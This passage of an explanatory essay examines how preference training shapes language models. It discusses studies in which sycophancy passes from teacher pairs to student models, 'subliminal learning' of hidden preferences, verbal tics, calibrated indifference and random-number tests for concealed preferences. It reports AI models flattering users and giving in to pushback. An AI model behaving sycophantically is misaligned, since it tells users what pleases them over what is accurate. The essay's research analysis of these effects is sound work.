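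This policy favours anything $C$ is more likely to write than $R$ is, whether or not it makes an answer better. The student has to infer the ratio from the answers in the dataset, and it seems to extend what it learns to situations outside the dataset.

Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of how often the two teachers gave in explained 76% of the variation in how often the students did. They interpreted this as sycophancy itself being transferred. But larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, and each pair of teachers came from one family, so the teachers' difference in sycophancy largely tracks their difference in size. Students learning to resemble a larger model in general, for instance by acting more readily on a user's latest instruction, would produce much the same correlation.

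Filtering out 60,000 examples made little difference, although the same method had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by deleting 30,000. Training on a random 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect. Six other training methods that contrast a preferred answer with a rejected one gave rates at least as high as DPO's, whereas imitating only the preferred answers produced less than half the increase.

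Tie labels and uncertainty estimates offer little protection in this case. The larger model usually writes the better answer, so the pairs aren't near-ties, and reward models trained on such consistent labels would presumably agree with each other. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, which may happen by accident when a judge picks from a large pool of models. Preference data from such a pool slightly lowered sycophancy in Tülu 3, another open model, but its rate more than doubled when the team had the two Qwen models rewrite the answers to the same prompts.

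None of these labels came from human raters. People who compare outputs from several models could pass on hidden traits of whichever model they usually prefer, but the experiments don't test that. They also cover only one kind of sycophancy, in models of 7–8 billion parameters.

Blank and colleagues relate their result to subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In that work, a model with an induced preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The second model learned by imitation, and the effect depended on the two models sharing a starting point. The sycophancy experiments are more worrying for ordinary training, because the trait passed from Qwen models to an unrelated student model.

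### Situations that no pair covers

OLMo's labels contain almost no information about how to answer a user who pushes back, so the shared network's output in those cases depends on what it learned from pairs about other things. Christiano once described a model that was trained to produce text with positive sentiment and steered every conversation towards a wedding party. Raters would surely have objected to a wedding in an unrelated answer, but only if they had been shown such an answer.

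Uncertainty estimates suit this cause better than any other, although penalties based on them can create habits of their own.

A rater who compares two outputs also can't judge how often a model does something. She may like or not mind "Great question!" the first time, but she would object if twenty answers in a row began with it. A phrase can therefore become maddeningly common even if every label accurately records what a rater thought.

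*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure such phrases. Its first version, titled *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models*, covered 160,000 interactions with eight commercial and open models. An index combining flattering openers, stock transitions, professions of empathy and overused words ranged from 0.295 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.590 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The phrases became about 110% more frequent between the first and twentieth turns of a conversation, a kind of repetition that comparisons of single answers would miss.

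In that version, Wu and colleagues blamed RLHF, on the grounds that raters mistake agreeableness for quality. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because it compared only finished models and not the same model before and after preference training. They also give the data collection period as 1–15 March 2026, yet their results include Claude Opus 4.7, which was released on 16 April according to Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.7*. They have since turned the paper into a review of other research, in which they describe comparable measurements for the newest models as sparse.

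Other evidence of distinctive habits also doesn't show whether preference training caused them. Sun, Yin and colleagues, in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that could tell which of five chat models had written a text 97.1% of the time. The habits are clearly stable, but they could come from any stage of training. Juzek and Ward, in *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, identified 21 words whose spread in scientific abstracts is probably due to language models, but they treat the cause of the models' overuse as a puzzle. To attribute a habit to preference training, researchers need the same model from before and after that training, which Blank and colleagues had for OLMo, and ideally a second run with the labels changed.

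### Making tied outputs equally likely

Tie labels leave inherited habits alone, so a developer might also train the model to be indifferent wherever raters are. If raters see no difference between a list and a paragraph, and the reference policy favours lists 80:20, training would aim for 50:50. This idea, called calibrated indifference, treats the reference policy's odds as another accident to correct.

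It requires a small reward against the more common output. To make two outputs equally likely, the margin has to offset the reference odds exactly:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

For an 80:20 split at $\beta = 0.1$, that is a penalty of 0.14 on lists. In the formula from *Verbalized Sampling*, it amounts to setting $\alpha = -\beta$, a bias against typical text just strong enough to reduce $\gamma$ to zero.

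Applying that correction to every output would be a disaster. The term $-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels the reference policy out of the KL penalty, and the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Nothing would then keep the policy near ordinary language except the reward model, which is least reliable on strange text. The correction is safe only within a set of outputs that somebody has judged to be equally good.

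Even inside such a set, "equally likely" depends on how one counts the answers. Suppose a good answer can have one, two or three sentences, and each sentence has ten acceptable wordings. There are then 10 one-sentence answers, 100 two-sentence answers and 1,000 three-sentence answers. If every text is equally likely, the policy writes three sentences about 90% of the time, so it favours longer answers even though no rater did.

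Developers could give equal probability to each format instead of each text, and keep the reference odds within each format. But the share of lists would then depend on how they divide the formats. Lists would make up half of all answers if the formats are lists and paragraphs, but two thirds if numbered and bulleted lists count separately. The raters' indifference doesn't settle which division is right. Keeping the reference odds between formats as well avoids the question, because the total probability of lists then stays the same however finely they are divided.

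Near-ties also form chains. Suppose each of 20 outputs is better than the one before by a margin of 0.1, too little for a rater to notice. Raters would still prefer the last output to the first 87% of the time. Making each neighbouring pair equally likely makes the best and worst outputs equally likely too. Ordinary tie labels also push all these margins towards zero, but they preserve any tendency the reference policy had to write the better outputs.

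That tendency can matter a great deal when a tie means "can't tell". In the earlier example, a rater who doesn't program sees no difference between two scripts, one of which crashes. If the reference policy writes the working script 80% of the time, equalising the two raises the share of crashing scripts from 20% to 50%. Calibrated indifference is therefore reasonable only where careful judges have confirmed that two outputs are equal and where variety is worth having. Variety is probably worth having when the outputs are colours of the rainbow, but a programmer who wants consistent indentation would rather the model kept favouring one style.

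### Random numbers as a test of hidden preferences

A second version of the idea uses tasks in which the correct behaviour is a distribution, such as picking a random integer from 0 to 99 or putting words in random order. Training would reward the model for spreading its answers evenly over many attempts. The owl experiment suggests that a hidden preference can leak into a string of numbers. If so, perfectly random numbers might indicate that there is no hidden preference, and training for randomness might remove one.

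The argument is right that if a model's number sequences are exactly uniform whatever its preferences are, they carry no information about those preferences, so another model can't learn them from the sequences. But the first model may still have those preferences. A computer program can call a random-number generator and still favour owls in everything else it does. A language model could likewise learn to spread its numbers evenly as one narrow skill, without any change to how it writes essays or gives advice.

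Checking for randomness is also difficult. In 10,000 draws, each of the 100 integers should appear about 100 times, give or take 10, so a model that picks one integer 10% too often looks much like a fair one. Detecting a 1% excess with confidence would take about nine million draws. Even if every integer appeared equally often, successive draws could still follow a pattern. There are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of ten such numbers, far too many to check by counting.

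An uneven result would be just as hard to interpret. People asked for a random number have favourites, and a model trained on human text may have copied them. Training the model to choose evenly would then remove a harmless habit. It would also spoil the numbers as a test, since a model can pass a test it has trained on for reasons unrelated to its preferences.

An experiment could show whether the training helps. Researchers would give several copies of a model a known preference, train half of them on random-number tasks, and look for the preference in unrelated conversations and in new models trained on the copies' outputs. If the preference were equally strong in both halves, the training would have taught the models only to produce random numbers.

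### Recovering variety

Research on models' loss of variety is relevant to the more modest aim of weakening visible habits. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) presents further training as a cure for outputs that vary too little or too much. Calibrated indifference requires avoiding both faults, since a model that names invented colours as readily as real ones has more variety but is worse.

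Changing the prompt can restore some variety without any training. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes replacing a request such as "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and the probability of each. The reasoning is that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a well-worn joke, while a request for five typically gets a varied set. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did and recovered about two thirds of the variety the model had before post-training. Preference training had evidently made other answers less likely without erasing them.

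The method may work about as well without the stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request for all the answers a model could give. On a set of simple questions with up to 50 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 90% of the possible answers with the plain request and 84% when it also had to state probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89% and 90%. A user who wants something other than the usual joke can apparently get most of the benefit by asking for a list. That doesn't help someone who asks for one answer and gets the same numbered list as everyone else, so retraining would still be useful, provided its developers could say which outputs should be equally likely.
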